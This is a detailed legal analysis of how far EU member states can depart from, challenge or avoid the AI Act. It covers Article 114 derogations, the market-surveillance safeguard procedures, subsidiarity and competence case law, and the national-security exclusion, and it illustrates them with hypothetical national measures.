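Upper Austria, one of Austria's nine provinces, drafted a new law that would have imposed a three-year ban on genetically modified crops and on breeding and releasing transgenic animals for hunting and fishing. Austria notified the Commission of the draft in March 2003 and included a scientific report. The European Food Safety Authority advised the Commission that the report contained no new evidence, and the Commission rejected Austria's request that September.

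The province and the Austrian government challenged the decision before the Court of First Instance. They pointed to the region's small farms and many organic producers, but small farms are common across the EU, and nothing showed that the region had unusual ecosystems. At the hearing they could not say whether any genetically modified organisms had been found there. The judges did not examine the scientific evidence, because a state must meet all the conditions and Austria had failed one. They also rejected an argument from precaution, because precaution cannot replace a missing condition. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, records that the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal (C-439/05 P) in September 2007.

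Germany's case was about heavy metals in toys. A 2009 directive set new EU limits, but Germany thought its own, which matched the previous EU standard, protected children better. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 March 2012* (2012), Germany asked on 20 January 2011 to keep its limits, and waited more than thirteen months for an answer. The Commission refused for arsenic, antimony and mercury, and allowed the lead and barium limits only until July 2013. Germany went to court, and the European Court of Justice (2013) announced that Germany could keep applying all its limits until the General Court had ruled.

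Germany gained little from the case. *The Court, in line with the General Court, confirms the Commission's ban* (2015), the European Court of Justice's press release on the appeal (C-360/14 P), gives the result for each metal. The General Court annulled the decision on lead because the Commission's reasoning was contradictory, and did not need to rule on barium because the EU limit had changed in the meantime. On the other three metals, Germany had not proved that its limits gave better protection than the new EU limits, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal.

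Germany had the easier kind of case, since it was defending an old rule on health grounds, and it still failed for three of the five metals. A government defending an old AI rule would probably find the proof harder. Arsenic limits are at least numerical, but it is much less obvious how to show that a national duty to explain an algorithm's decisions protects people better than the Act's rules on documentation and human oversight.

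### A national ban on an AI model

Suppose Slovenia's parliament bans a newly released general-purpose model in 2027 after a study finds that the model gives amateurs usable help in making a toxin. Slovenia notifies the Commission of the ban under Article 114(5), which covers new national rules.

The study is new scientific evidence, so Slovenia may meet that requirement. It is less clear that the problem arose after June 2024. The model is new, but legislators had already considered the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons when they wrote the Act's rules on systemic risk.

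The ban fails on two other conditions. A new national rule must be about the environment or the working environment, but the ban is meant to protect public health and security. Slovenia could raise the health problem with the Commission under Article 114(8), which obliges the Commission to examine whether to propose EU measures, but this would not authorise a ban in the meantime. The problem must also be specific to Slovenia, and the model would give the same help to a user in Lyon as to one in Ljubljana. Better evidence would not help the ban meet either condition, and stronger evidence that the model is dangerous everywhere would weaken the case for a separate Slovenian rule.

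States have a small opening in the words "working environment". A state could argue that AI systems that set the pace of work in warehouses injure people, and it might find new research to support this, but it would also have to show a problem specific to that state. Language could conceivably create one. If a system that gives safety instructions to dockworkers made dangerous mistakes in Maltese but worked well in more widely spoken languages, Malta would have a better claim than Upper Austria had. Even then, a derogation would help only with rules that bind the software's maker, since Article 2(11) of the Act already permits stricter rules for employers.

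### Restricting a single system

Article 114(10) provides that harmonising laws should, in appropriate cases, let states take provisional measures under EU control. The AI Act does this in Articles 79 to 83, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. Under these articles, a national authority can restrict a system first and the EU reviews the restriction afterwards, whereas a state using the Treaty derogation must wait for approval before it applies its rule.

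The procedure starts with *Article 79*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. If an authority has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company must make the correction everywhere in the EU, not only in the country that ordered it. If the company does not act adequately, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled, and notify the Commission and the other states.

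The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other states must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If someone objects, Article 81 applies. The Commission consults the national authority and the company, and decides within six months of the original notification. If it finds the measure justified, all member states must restrict the system. Otherwise the state that acted must withdraw its measure. If the fault lies in a technical standard that the provider followed, the Commission also starts a procedure against the standard.

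The deadlines are much shorter for practices that the Act bans. Suppose that Spain's authority finds an app, built by a small developer on another company's model, designed to turn people's ordinary photographs into nude images without their consent. The developer ignores an order to withdraw the app, so Spain prohibits it and notifies the other member states on 1 March 2027. They have 30 days to object, until 31 March. If one of them does, the Commission must decide within 60 days of the notification, by 30 April.

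A national authority can keep a system off its own market for several months, even if the Commission eventually disagrees, but only if it first finds a breach of the Act. The Commission can also object to a national measure and then rule on its own objection, and the state can challenge that ruling only before the Court of Justice.

The procedure does not cover every AI system. *Recital 157*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, lists three groups: high-risk systems that present a risk, banned systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. In another recital, which the Institute also reproduces, the legislators wrote that authorities may act on all AI systems when they present a risk "in accordance with this Regulation". That wording is wider, but it seems to add little for systems on which the Act imposes no duties, since Article 79 lets an authority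 restrict only systems that fail to comply. A dangerous recipe chatbot that complies with the transparency rules would probably fall outside the procedure. Other EU law, such as the general consumer product safety rules, may cover some of these cases.

Two further provisions make the high-risk rules harder to avoid. *Article 80*, again in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lets an authority examine a system that the provider has classed as not high-risk. Under *Article 83*, as published by the European Commission, if a high-risk system lacks its CE marking (the sign by which a provider declares that a product meets EU requirements), its registration or its technical documentation, the authority can demand a remedy and then restrict the system if the fault persists, without having to show that the system is dangerous.

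### Systems that comply and still pose a risk

A system may be dangerous even if its provider has followed every rule. In that case, the European Commission's *Article 82* lets an authority require the company to remove the risk, after evaluating the system and consulting the national body responsible for fundamental rights. The grounds are broader than those in Article 79 because they cover other aspects of public interest protection as well as health, safety and fundamental rights. The state must immediately inform the Commission and the other states, and the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

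The Act comes closest to letting a state act on its own judgment of danger when a system complies with the rules but still poses a risk. For example, a certified program that ranks patients in emergency departments might meet the Act's accuracy requirements, yet a Danish authority might find that it regularly ranks elderly patients with unusual symptoms too low. The authority could then order a correction without identifying any rule that the provider broke. If the provider cannot remove the risk, the order may amount to a ban.

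Article 82, however, covers only high-risk systems, so it has nothing to apply to until December 2027. It requires the Commission to consult without undue delay but, unlike Article 81, sets no fixed deadline and does not treat silence as agreement. A Danish order could therefore remain in dispute for a long time. Article 82 also permits measures only against a particular system after an evaluation. Denmark would have to defend a law banning all AI triage in hospitals through the routes that apply to general rules.

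### Why general-purpose models are mostly out of reach

Articles 79 to 83 do not let a national authority ban a general-purpose model, because they cover AI systems and only the Commission enforces the duties of model providers. Under *Article 88*, national authorities may ask the Commission to act when this is necessary for their own tasks.

The AI Office alone also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as its chatbot. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. An authority that suspects a breach can send a reasoned request, and under the European Commission's *Article 75* the AI Office must say within four months whether it intends to act and, if not, why. A government that thinks a chatbot is harming people now could therefore wait four months and still be refused.

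An authority can still act against another company's product that runs on the model. If a Belgian firm sells a recruitment tool built on an American model, and the tool breaches the Act once the high-risk duties apply, the Belgian authority can take the tool off the market. If the authority cannot get the information about the model that it needs to finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The model stays on sale, and other firms can keep building on it.

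### No help for states that want less

A government that finds the Act too strict cannot use these procedures to loosen it. Article 114(4) does not expressly require the national provisions a state keeps to be stricter, but in the cases on additives and toys the Court required the state to prove that its rule protected health better than the EU rule. A state that wanted to let schools use emotion recognition, which the Act bans, could hardly prove that. The safeguard procedure gives authorities powers to correct, restrict or remove systems, but none to excuse a breach.

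The safeguard procedure can override a lenient state. Suppose a provider's home authority has tolerated a system for years, and an authority in another member state finds a breach and bans it. The home authority may object, but if the Commission sides with the stricter country, or if nobody objects in time, the home authority must restrict the system too.

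## Can subsidiarity or limits on EU powers free a state from the Act?

A government that can neither add to the Act nor get permission to depart from it may argue that the EU had no right to pass the rule. Three principles in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union could support this argument. Under conferral, the EU has only the powers that the member states gave it in the treaties. Subsidiarity applies where the EU and the states share a power, as they do over the internal market. The EU may then act only if the states cannot achieve the objective well enough themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. Under proportionality, the content of the law must go no further than its objective requires.

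A state can challenge an EU law in court on the grounds of subsidiarity or the limits on EU powers, but neither principle excuses it from following a law that is still in force.

### Who may decide that an EU law is invalid

An EU law counts as valid until the Court of Justice annuls it or declares it invalid. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), any member state can ask the Court to annul a law, but it must sue within two months. The Court's procedural rules add 24 days for laws published in the Official Journal, so the period ended on 7 October 2024 for the original AI Act and on 19 October 2026 for the Digital Omnibus, which amended it. After an amendment, the Court allows a new action only against the provisions that changed and any others that form a whole with them, so the Omnibus did not reopen the whole Act to challenge.

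After the deadline, a challenge can still reach the Court of Justice through a national judge. Suppose that in 2028 a Portuguese city uses a program to flag suspicious welfare claims, and the national authority orders it to stop until it has carried out the fundamental-rights assessment that Article 27 of the Act requires. The city could sue, arguing that Article 27 is invalid. The judge can reject that argument but cannot accept it, because the Court held in *Foto-Frost* (314/85, 1987) that only it can declare an EU law invalid. A judge who thinks the city may be right must refer the question to the Court, and can suspend the order in the meantime only under strict conditions.

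A government that missed its own deadline is in a weaker position than the city. When the Commission sues a state for breaking EU law, the Court does not let the state defend itself by attacking a directive or decision it could have challenged in time. This is less clear for regulations such as the AI Act, because Article 277 TFEU lets parties contest a regulation after the deadline in a case where it is at issue. But the Court would still decide whether the Act is valid, and a state that had ignored the Act and lost would have been in breach all along.

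Winning would not exempt the state either. The Court would strike down the provision for all 27 states, and it could keep the provision in force until the legislators replaced it.

No government appears to have asked the Court to annul the AI Act. None appears to have challenged the Digital Omnibus either, but this is less certain. The Official Journal takes several weeks to announce new cases, so an action filed on the last day allowed might not appear there until early December 2026.

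The closest parallel is a Hungarian case about another 2024 regulation based on Article 114 TFEU, the European Media Freedom Act. On 10 July 2024, Hungary asked the Court to annul the whole regulation or, failing that, particular articles, including those on public broadcasters and the protection of journalists (*Hungary v European Parliament and Council of the European Union*, 2024). The case (C-486/24) was still pending in January 2026, when the civil liberties network Liberties (2026) submitted observations on it, and the Institute of European Media Law's *Annual ERA/EMR Conference on European Media Law 2026* (2026) still listed it in May. Hungary has since changed government and could withdraw the action. If the Court rules, the judgment will matter for the AI Act, because both laws use the EU's internal market power to regulate public bodies and protect fundamental rights.

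### The national parliaments' objection

National parliaments can object earlier, while a law is still a proposal. Under Protocol 2 to the treaties, they have eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, a formal statement that the proposal breaches subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, for a total of 54 in the present EU.

If the objections reach a third of the votes, currently 18, the Commission must review its proposal. For proposals on police and criminal justice cooperation, the threshold for this "yellow card" is a quarter, or 14 votes. The Commission may then keep, amend or withdraw the proposal, but it must give reasons. An "orange card" needs a simple majority of the votes, 28. If the Commission still maintains the proposal, either the Council, by 55% of its members, or the European Parliament, by a majority of the votes cast, can stop it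 on subsidiarity grounds.

National parliaments have reached the yellow threshold three times but have never reached the orange one. In 2012 they objected to a proposed regulation on the right to strike, which the Commission withdrew while denying that it breached subsidiarity. In 2013 they objected to the proposed European Public Prosecutor's Office, and in 2016 to stricter rules on workers posted abroad. The Commission kept both proposals, and both eventually became law in some form, though not every state joined the Prosecutor's Office.

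The AI Act did not come close to a yellow card. The European Parliament's database entry for the 2021 draft, *COM(2021)0206*, lists seven contributions from national chambers and no reasoned opinions. One contribution, from the French Senate, arrived in April 2023, long after the eight weeks had ended. Formal objections were rare in 2021, although parliaments were corresponding more with the European Commission. The Commission counted 16 reasoned opinions that year, with no more than three on any one proposal. The Media Freedom Act drew four reasoned opinions in 2022, according to the Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)640* (2023).

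Chambers that commented on the 2026 amendment, or on the wider package of digital proposals to which it belonged, included the Portuguese Parliament, the Czech Chamber of Deputies and the senates of Italy, the Netherlands and Romania. The Council circulated all five texts under the heading "Opinion". When Sweden's parliament objected to a draft law on space activities in its *Reasoned Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2025), the heading was "Reasoned Opinion". The European Parliament normally cites any reasoned opinions at the head of its legislative resolutions, but its resolution on the amendment, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), cites none.

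Critics outside the parliaments did raise subsidiarity. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was pushing far-reaching changes through a fast procedure meant for technical amendments, contrary to subsidiarity and proportionality. The complaint about haste may be fair, but subsidiarity concerns which level of government should act and has little to do with speed. Parliament and Council also adopted the amendment through the ordinary legislative procedure, after three advisory opinions.

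### How the Court has treated such claims

The outcome of a challenge depends heavily on whether the state argues that the EU lacks the power to act (a competence plea) or accepts that power but argues that the EU should have left the matter to the states (a subsidiarity plea).

| Case | Law under attack | Competence plea | Subsidiarity plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tobacco Advertising* (C-376/98, 2000) | Near-total ban on tobacco advertising | Succeeded; the Court annulled the whole directive | Raised, not decided |
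| *Vodafone* (C-58/08, 2010) | Caps on mobile roaming charges | Failed | Failed |
| *Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016) | Rules on tobacco products, including a ban on menthol cigarettes | Failed | Failed |
| *Denmark v Parliament and Council* (C-19/23, 2025) | Directive on adequate minimum wages | Succeeded in part | Not raised |

In *Tobacco Advertising*, Germany challenged a directive that banned almost every form of tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The EU had used its internal-market power, now Article 114 TFEU, because the treaties did not let it harmonise health law. The Court held that this is not a general power to regulate the market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for trade or remove appreciable distortions of competition, and differences between national laws are not enough on their own. Banning tobacco advertising in magazines might have helped magazines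 to circulate between countries, but banning it on ashtrays, parasols and hotel posters did nothing for trade in those products. The directive also let states keep stricter rules and did not guarantee free movement for products that complied with it.

The judgment left legislators plenty of room. The Court accepted that they could act against future obstacles if these were likely, and that health could be a decisive factor in their choices once the market conditions were met. The EU adopted a narrower ban in 2003. Germany challenged that too, but the Court upheld it in 2006.

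Later cases confirmed this generous reading. In *Vodafone*, mobile operators challenged the EU's roaming caps. No state had yet capped the charges in a way that split the market, but the Court accepted that public pressure over high prices made diverging national laws likely. In a 2015 case about the EU's ban on seal products, the Court held that legislators need only describe the general situation that led them to act, without naming the states whose laws cause the problem. Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, points out that recital 3 of the AI Act fits this formula because it mentions "certain Member States" that had explored national AI rules without identifying them.

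The Court has never annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity. In *Vodafone* the operators argued that states could have dealt with retail prices themselves. The Court answered that retail and wholesale prices depend on each other, so the EU could reasonably regulate both. In *Philip Morris* the claimants argued that states could protect their citizens' health without EU help. The Court replied that the directive also aimed to remove differences between national rules, which would remain if menthol were left to the states. This reasoning applies to almost any internal-market law, since no state can harmonise 27 legal systems alone. In a parallel case decided the same day, Poland argued that menthol cigarettes were particularly important in a few countries. The Court held that subsidiarity does not depend on the situation of any one state. On that reasoning, a government could not escape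 the AI Act by showing that its own AI law worked well.

Proportionality challenges to market laws usually fail too. The Court asks only whether the legislators' choice was manifestly inappropriate. It applies a stricter test when an EU law itself seriously intrudes on fundamental rights, and in 2014 it annulled the EU's data retention directive under that test. A state complaining about the cost of the AI Act's paperwork could expect the lenient test.

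Denmark's challenge to the EU's minimum wage directive is the most useful recent case for a state. Article 153(5) TFEU excludes pay from the EU's power over social policy, and Denmark asked the Court to annul the entire directive. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, agreed with Denmark, but in November 2025 the judges annulled only a list of criteria for setting and updating statutory minimum wages and a rule against lowering those wages under automatic indexation. They upheld the rest, including the duty to promote collective bargaining, because the exclusion covers only direct interference in pay. Denmark has no statutory minimum wage, so neither annulled part applied to it.

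### Do parts of the AI Act go beyond Article 114?

A challenger would struggle to show that the EU lacks power over companies that sell AI across borders, and would do better to attack the Act's rules on public bodies. Suppose a Spanish region writes its own program to rank applicants for social housing and never offers it to anyone else. Once the high-risk duties apply, the region will owe the duties of both provider and deployer, although no product crosses a border and no company competes with it. The region could cite *Tobacco Advertising*, in which the Court of Justice found that a ban on advertising on ashtrays did nothing to help trade in them.

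The fundamental-rights assessment in Article 27 is especially open to a challenge to the EU's powers. Gill-Pedro argues that public bodies may ask more questions than the Act requires because their assessments do not serve the free movement of AI products. A state that wants to do less can use the same reasoning to argue that, if the assessment does nothing for the market, a market power is an odd basis for requiring it. The EU has no general power to legislate on human rights, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly creates none. Marusvić accepts that the Act supports the market by preventing fragmentation, but considers the legal basis open to challenge where a law reaches deeply into rights, criminal law or healthcare and serves the market only marginally.

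A challenger could also argue that the internal-market power does not support the AI Act's rules on police use, because those rules bind the police themselves. In 2006 the Court annulled the Council's approval of an agreement that gave United States border authorities access to airline passenger records, because that power could not support a measure about data processing for public security. Three years later the Court upheld the data retention directive on the same power, but only because the directive governed what telecoms companies stored and left police access to national law.

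The Council Legal Service's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022) answers much of this question. The Council's lawyers were advising an institution that was about to adopt the law, so they were not neutral, but their argument is careful. They concluded that the draft was mainly a product-safety law and that its effects on policing were incidental. It did not require police to use AI systems and, except for live biometric identification, did not decide whether they could. The lawyers noted that the EU had already used Article 114 for public procurement and for the accessibility of public bodies' websites. They also relied on the Court's 2019 judgment on the EU's firearms directive (C-482/17). Legislators had tightened that directive to protect the public from terrorism and crime, but the Court still accepted it as an internal-market measure because differing safety rules for goods obstruct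 trade.

The final Act intrudes further on policing than the draft did, for example by requiring authorisation for certain searches of recorded footage for a suspect. But that rule and the limits on live identification rest on Article 16 TFEU, the EU's power over data protection. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"*, a civil liberties group's summary of the opinion, reports that the lawyers thought this second basis necessary because protecting personal data was a distinct objective, though inseparable from the market one. A competence challenge based only on Article 114, the internal market power, would therefore not reach the Act's most intrusive rules on police.

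For the Spanish region, the main obstacle is *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (C-465/00, 2003). The Court held that a law based on the EU's internal-market power must aim to improve the market as a whole, but need not have a link to cross-border trade in every situation it covers. It therefore rejected the objection that EU data protection law, which then rested on that power, could not cover a purely domestic matter, in this case a duty on Austrian public bodies to report their highest earners' names and salaries to the national audit office. Public bodies also buy much of their AI from companies, and those products would be harder to sell if national rules for public bodies differed.

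The Court would therefore probably uphold the Act. If it struck down any part, that would more likely be Article 27 than the rules on providers. The Court can remove individual provisions and leave the rest of a law in force, as it did in the minimum-wage judgment. A state might also challenge the duty on employers to tell staff about high-risk AI at work, since Article 114(2) excludes the rights and interests of employees. The Court could answer, as it did on pay, that the exclusion covers only direct interference, though a duty to inform workers is closer to ordinary employment law than anything else in the Act. Even if the state won, only that duty on its employers would go, and its developers would still have to meet all of their obligations.

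### Ireland and Denmark

Ireland and Denmark do have a lawful exemption that comes from the limits on EU powers. When they accepted earlier treaty changes, they negotiated protocols that keep them out of some EU cooperation on policing and justice. Recitals 40 and 41 of the AI Act apply those protocols to the rules based on Article 16 TFEU. Denmark is not bound by the Act's limits on police use of live biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction, or by the rule on searches of recorded footage, where they concern data processing for police and criminal justice cooperation. Ireland is exempt only where it has stayed out of the underlying EU cooperation rules.

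The exemption would have been much wider if the legislators had based the police provisions on Article 87 TFEU, the power over police cooperation, because the protocols cover that whole field. Since the high-risk rules rest on Article 114 instead, Danish and Irish police will have to follow them once the rules begin to apply.

### Courts that refuse to follow Luxembourg

The Court of Justice considers itself the final judge of the EU's powers, but several national constitutional courts do not fully accept this. They reason that the EU's powers come from national acts of consent, so a national court may check whether the EU has exceeded those powers.

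Germany's Federal Constitutional Court acted on this view on 5 May 2020, in a case about the European Central Bank's government bond-buying programme, the PSPP. The Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German judges held that the Court of Justice's review of proportionality was so deficient that its judgment exceeded the EU's powers and did not bind them. They gave the bank three months to show that the programme was proportionate, or the German central bank would have to stop taking part. The bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission opened infringement proceedings in 2021 and closed them that December, after Germany formally recognised the primacy of EU law.

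The AI Act would be hard to challenge under the German test. The EU must have manifestly exceeded its powers and significantly shifted the balance of powers at the states' expense, and the Court of Justice must first have had a chance to rule. Someone would need to bring a case, obtain a judgment upholding the disputed article, and then persuade the German judges that the Court's reasoning was indefensible. A rule on impact assessments for public bodies seems unlikely to meet this test.

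Other national courts have gone further. In 2016 Denmark's Supreme Court declined to follow the Court of Justice in a dispute over severance pay and ruled for the employer. It reasoned that Denmark's law on joining the EU gave no basis for an unwritten EU principle to override a Danish statute. That reasoning hardly applies to a written regulation like the AI Act. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution, and the Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice. Such rulings can change the outcome of a case at home, but under EU law they do not exempt the state from its obligations.

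A state could make a more orthodox argument from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to the states and also obliges the EU to respect their national identities, as expressed in their basic political and constitutional structures. The Court has accepted such arguments, mostly to justify restrictions on free movement. In 2010 it let Austria refuse to register a surname containing a noble title, because abolishing the nobility was part of the country's republican identity.

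Sweden, for example, might argue that its constitutional tradition of public access to official documents, which dates from 1766, should override the Act's requirement that authorities keep AI companies' source code confidential. The Court of Justice could take the tradition into account when interpreting that requirement, but a Swedish court could not set the requirement aside itself. In *RS* (C-430/21, 2022), a Romanian case, the Court of Justice held that a constitutional court which thinks an EU law violates national identity must ask the Court of Justice to rule on the law's validity.

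## How far does the national-security exclusion reach?

The Act itself contains a national-security exclusion, so a government that wants to keep its intelligence services' AI outside the Act need not start by arguing from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to the states. Where the exclusion applies, neither the maker nor the user of a system has any duties under the Act, and even the bans in Article 5 do not apply. The state does not have to notify the Commission or obtain its approval. The exclusion's reach therefore depends largely on what counts as a national-security purpose and who can check a government that claims one.

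### What Article 2(3) takes out of the Act

Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Digital Omnibus left the exclusion, Article 2(3), unchanged. The article begins with a general reservation that the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' competences concerning national security, whatever type of body performs the task for them. The operative rule then excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

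The exclusion in Article 2(3) also covers AI systems that stay outside the EU. The Act normally binds a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output, but not if they use the output only for military, defence or national-security purposes. A Canadian company could use AI in Ottawa to analyse satellite images for the Danish armed forces without complying with the Act.

The main limit on the exclusion in Article 2(3) is the word "exclusively". A program that a company sells only to intelligence services is outside the Act. If the company also sells it to police forces, it must comply, because the article does not exclude policing. The article lists marketing, putting into service and use as alternatives, so the Act can cover the sale of a program but not a particular use of it. An ordinary translation program on general sale is covered, but an intelligence service that uses it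 to read intercepted letters has no obligations under the Act for that use.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that monitors communications for an intelligence agency is exempt from the Act, just as the agency is. The same wording can also leave a state body subject to the Act. If an army uses its drones' recognition software to help the police control a riot, the purpose is not military and the Act applies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) support this reading, though they do not bind the courts. They tie the exclusion to the purpose of the system rather than the body that runs it.

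*Recital 24*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, explains that the legislators excluded military uses because they considered public international law the more appropriate framework. They based the national-security exclusion on the Treaty, the services' operational needs and existing national rules.

According to the same recital, a military or intelligence system comes back under the Act if anyone uses it for civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement or public security purposes, even temporarily. Whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies, and the Commission's guidelines add that they must check this before the new use begins.

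### How the Court answers governments that invoke national security

The Court of Justice has generally held that a state may decide how to protect itself, but that a security motive does not by itself remove a measure from EU law. Governments have often argued that EU law does not apply to national security.

In *Commission v Austria* (C-187/16, 2018), Austria had hired one company to print its passports, driving licences and other secure documents without the competitive tender that EU procurement law required. It argued that secrecy and reliable supply called for a single trusted printer. The Court accepted that Austria could define its own essential security interests, but held that it had to prove that it could not protect them through a tender. Austria could have required bidders to keep the information confidential.

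In *B.K.* (C-742/19, 2021), the Court refused to exclude the armed forces as a whole from the EU's working-time directive. *The EU directive on working time and the military* (Van der Jeught, 2022), a presentation by a press officer of the Court, sets out the facts. A former Slovenian non-commissioned officer had done round-the-clock guard duty at his barracks for a week each month, partly on active surveillance and partly waiting in case he was needed. He wanted the waiting time to count as working time. Germany, Spain and France intervened. The Court held that the directive covered ordinary guard duty, but not guard duty during military training or actual operations, in exceptional events, or where staff rotation was unsuitable or would inevitably harm operations.

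By the same reasoning, a defence ministry that uses AI to shortlist applicants for its accounts department probably cannot rely on Article 2(3). The system's purpose is recruitment, even if the successful applicant will handle the army's invoices.

The most important rulings for AI concern communications data. Under British law, ministers could order telecoms companies to give the security and intelligence agencies bulk traffic and location data, which record who contacted whom, when and from where. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17, 2020), the United Kingdom argued that this was a matter of national security and therefore outside the EU's authority. The Court held that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications applied, because the companies had to process their customers' data to comply with the orders.

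On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), the Court ruled on French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data. It held that EU law applies when a state imposes duties on private companies. When the state intercepts communications itself, without requiring companies to process anything, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights govern instead, except where the EU's rules on data processing by the police apply.

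In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also defined national security as a state's main interest in protecting its essential functions and its society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. The Commission's guidelines note that the Court has since found that road safety and the organisation of the courts fall outside the term.

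The governments did gain something, because a state facing a serious threat to national security may require companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data for a limited period. The threat must be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable. In *SpaceNet* (C-793/19, 2022), a challenge to Germany's retention law, the Court added that sufficiently concrete circumstances must point to the threat and that the general risk of serious crime is not enough.

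That test has not proved very strict in practice. In October 2021, France ordered companies to retain data for a year, citing a threat to national security, and it renewed the order in each of the next three years.

### Does the exclusion contradict the case law?

Legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) conflicts with these judgments. Courts must interpret security derogations from EU law strictly, and she reads *La Quadrature du Net* as confining the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, with no private company involved. Article 2(3), however, excludes private companies along with the state. She regards the Court's case law as part of primary law, which ranks with the treaties, so it would override the Act.

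She also sees a political motive. After the Court's rulings, governments tried in 2021 to write a similar exclusion into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. That proposal never became law, but almost the same words appeared in the AI Act. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, likewise call the exclusion contrary to the Court's case law.

The history is persuasive, but the legal conclusion does not follow so easily. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court interpreted a directive that excludes state security activities but also has an article letting states restrict privacy for national-security reasons. The Court reasoned that this article would be pointless if the directive already excluded every such restriction, so it read the exclusion as covering only what the state does itself. The AI Act has no general clause like that article, and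 its exclusion expressly covers private entities.

The judgment also contains evidence against Vogiatzoglou's reading. France and other governments had relied on the Court's 2006 ruling on airline passenger records, which placed data transfers by private airlines outside an older data protection directive. The Court answered that the older exclusion did not distinguish between public and private actors, whereas the newer directive required such a distinction. It thus recognised that legislators can exclude security activities regardless of who carries them out, and it raised no objection under the treaties.

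In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (2025), Constantino and van der Linden infer from *La Quadrature du Net* that the Treaty did not oblige the EU to exclude national security from the Act. That seems right, at least for rules on the companies that supply AI. But the EU was still free to include the exclusion. It was also free to pass no AI law at all, and it is difficult to find a Treaty article that requires it to regulate the tools of intelligence services.

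A challenger would have a better chance under the Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09, 2011), the Court struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums indefinitely. It held that the EU may choose when to legislate on equality, but once it does, it must pursue its aim coherently. A challenger could argue that a law meant to protect fundamental rights is incoherent if it drops that protection where surveillance is most intrusive. The Court would probably reply that the Act does not authorise any surveillance and that other human rights law still applies. In *Test-Achats*, by contrast, the exception contradicted the directive's own rule on equal treatment.

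Vogiatzoglou's argument is therefore a weak challenge to the validity of Article 2(3), but it is much stronger as a guide to interpreting it. The legislators tied the exclusion to Article 4(2) of the Treaty, so the Court will probably use its own definition of national security when it applies the Act. A government could not then enlarge the exclusion by calling road safety a security matter. The general reservation at the start of Article 2(3) would not help it much either, because the Court has already held that competence over national security does not exempt a state from EU law.

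Who would bear the burden of proof is less clear. In cases such as *Commission v Austria*, EU law applied and the state wanted an exception, so the state bore the burden. Article 2(3) determines whether the Act applies at all, so a government might argue that its critics must show that a use is not for national security. Since only the government has the evidence, that rule would make the exclusion very hard to police.

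Vogiatzoglou also objects that national security is hard to separate from public security, which remains under EU law. The Court has defined the two in similar terms, and terrorism can fall under either. On her reading, they differ mostly in time and severity. A threat to national security is severe and present or foreseeable, while risks to public security are general and permanent. She points out that a company putting a product on the market can hardly apply such a test in advance.

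The Act bans live facial recognition by police, with exceptions that include preventing a terrorist threat that is genuine and present, or genuine and foreseeable. The Court uses almost the same words for national security. The terrorism exception would have little purpose if all counterterrorism were already outside the Act, so police officers who use AI to stop an attack must, as a rule, comply with the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, too, the Act covers police work against threats to public security. An intelligence service that follows the same suspects to protect the state may still be outside the Act.

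### One system, three customers

Suppose a company in Tampere develops a program that compares faces in camera footage with a watchlist. In January 2028, after the high-risk duties for such systems have started to apply, it sells the program only to Finland's intelligence service. The contract limits the program to national-security work.

At this stage the company and the service are outside the Act. The company needs no CE marking, registration or technical documentation under the Act. If it built its face database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, the Act's ban on that practice would not apply, although data protection law could.

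In 2029 the company offers the program to the Finnish police, who want to find burglary suspects in recorded footage. Because the company has now marketed the program for law enforcement, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must document and assess the program before the sale. The police take on a deployer's duties. The intelligence service can keep using the program as before, because under recital 24 a product's coverage by the Act does not restrict its use for national security.

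Vogiatzoglou expects a supplier in this position to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The Act does not require this. The Tampere company could sell the compliant version to both customers, and would need a separate version only if the intelligence service wanted something the Act forbids or could not accept the paperwork that comes with a compliant product. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that building AI solely for national security in order to avoid the Act would be worthwhile.

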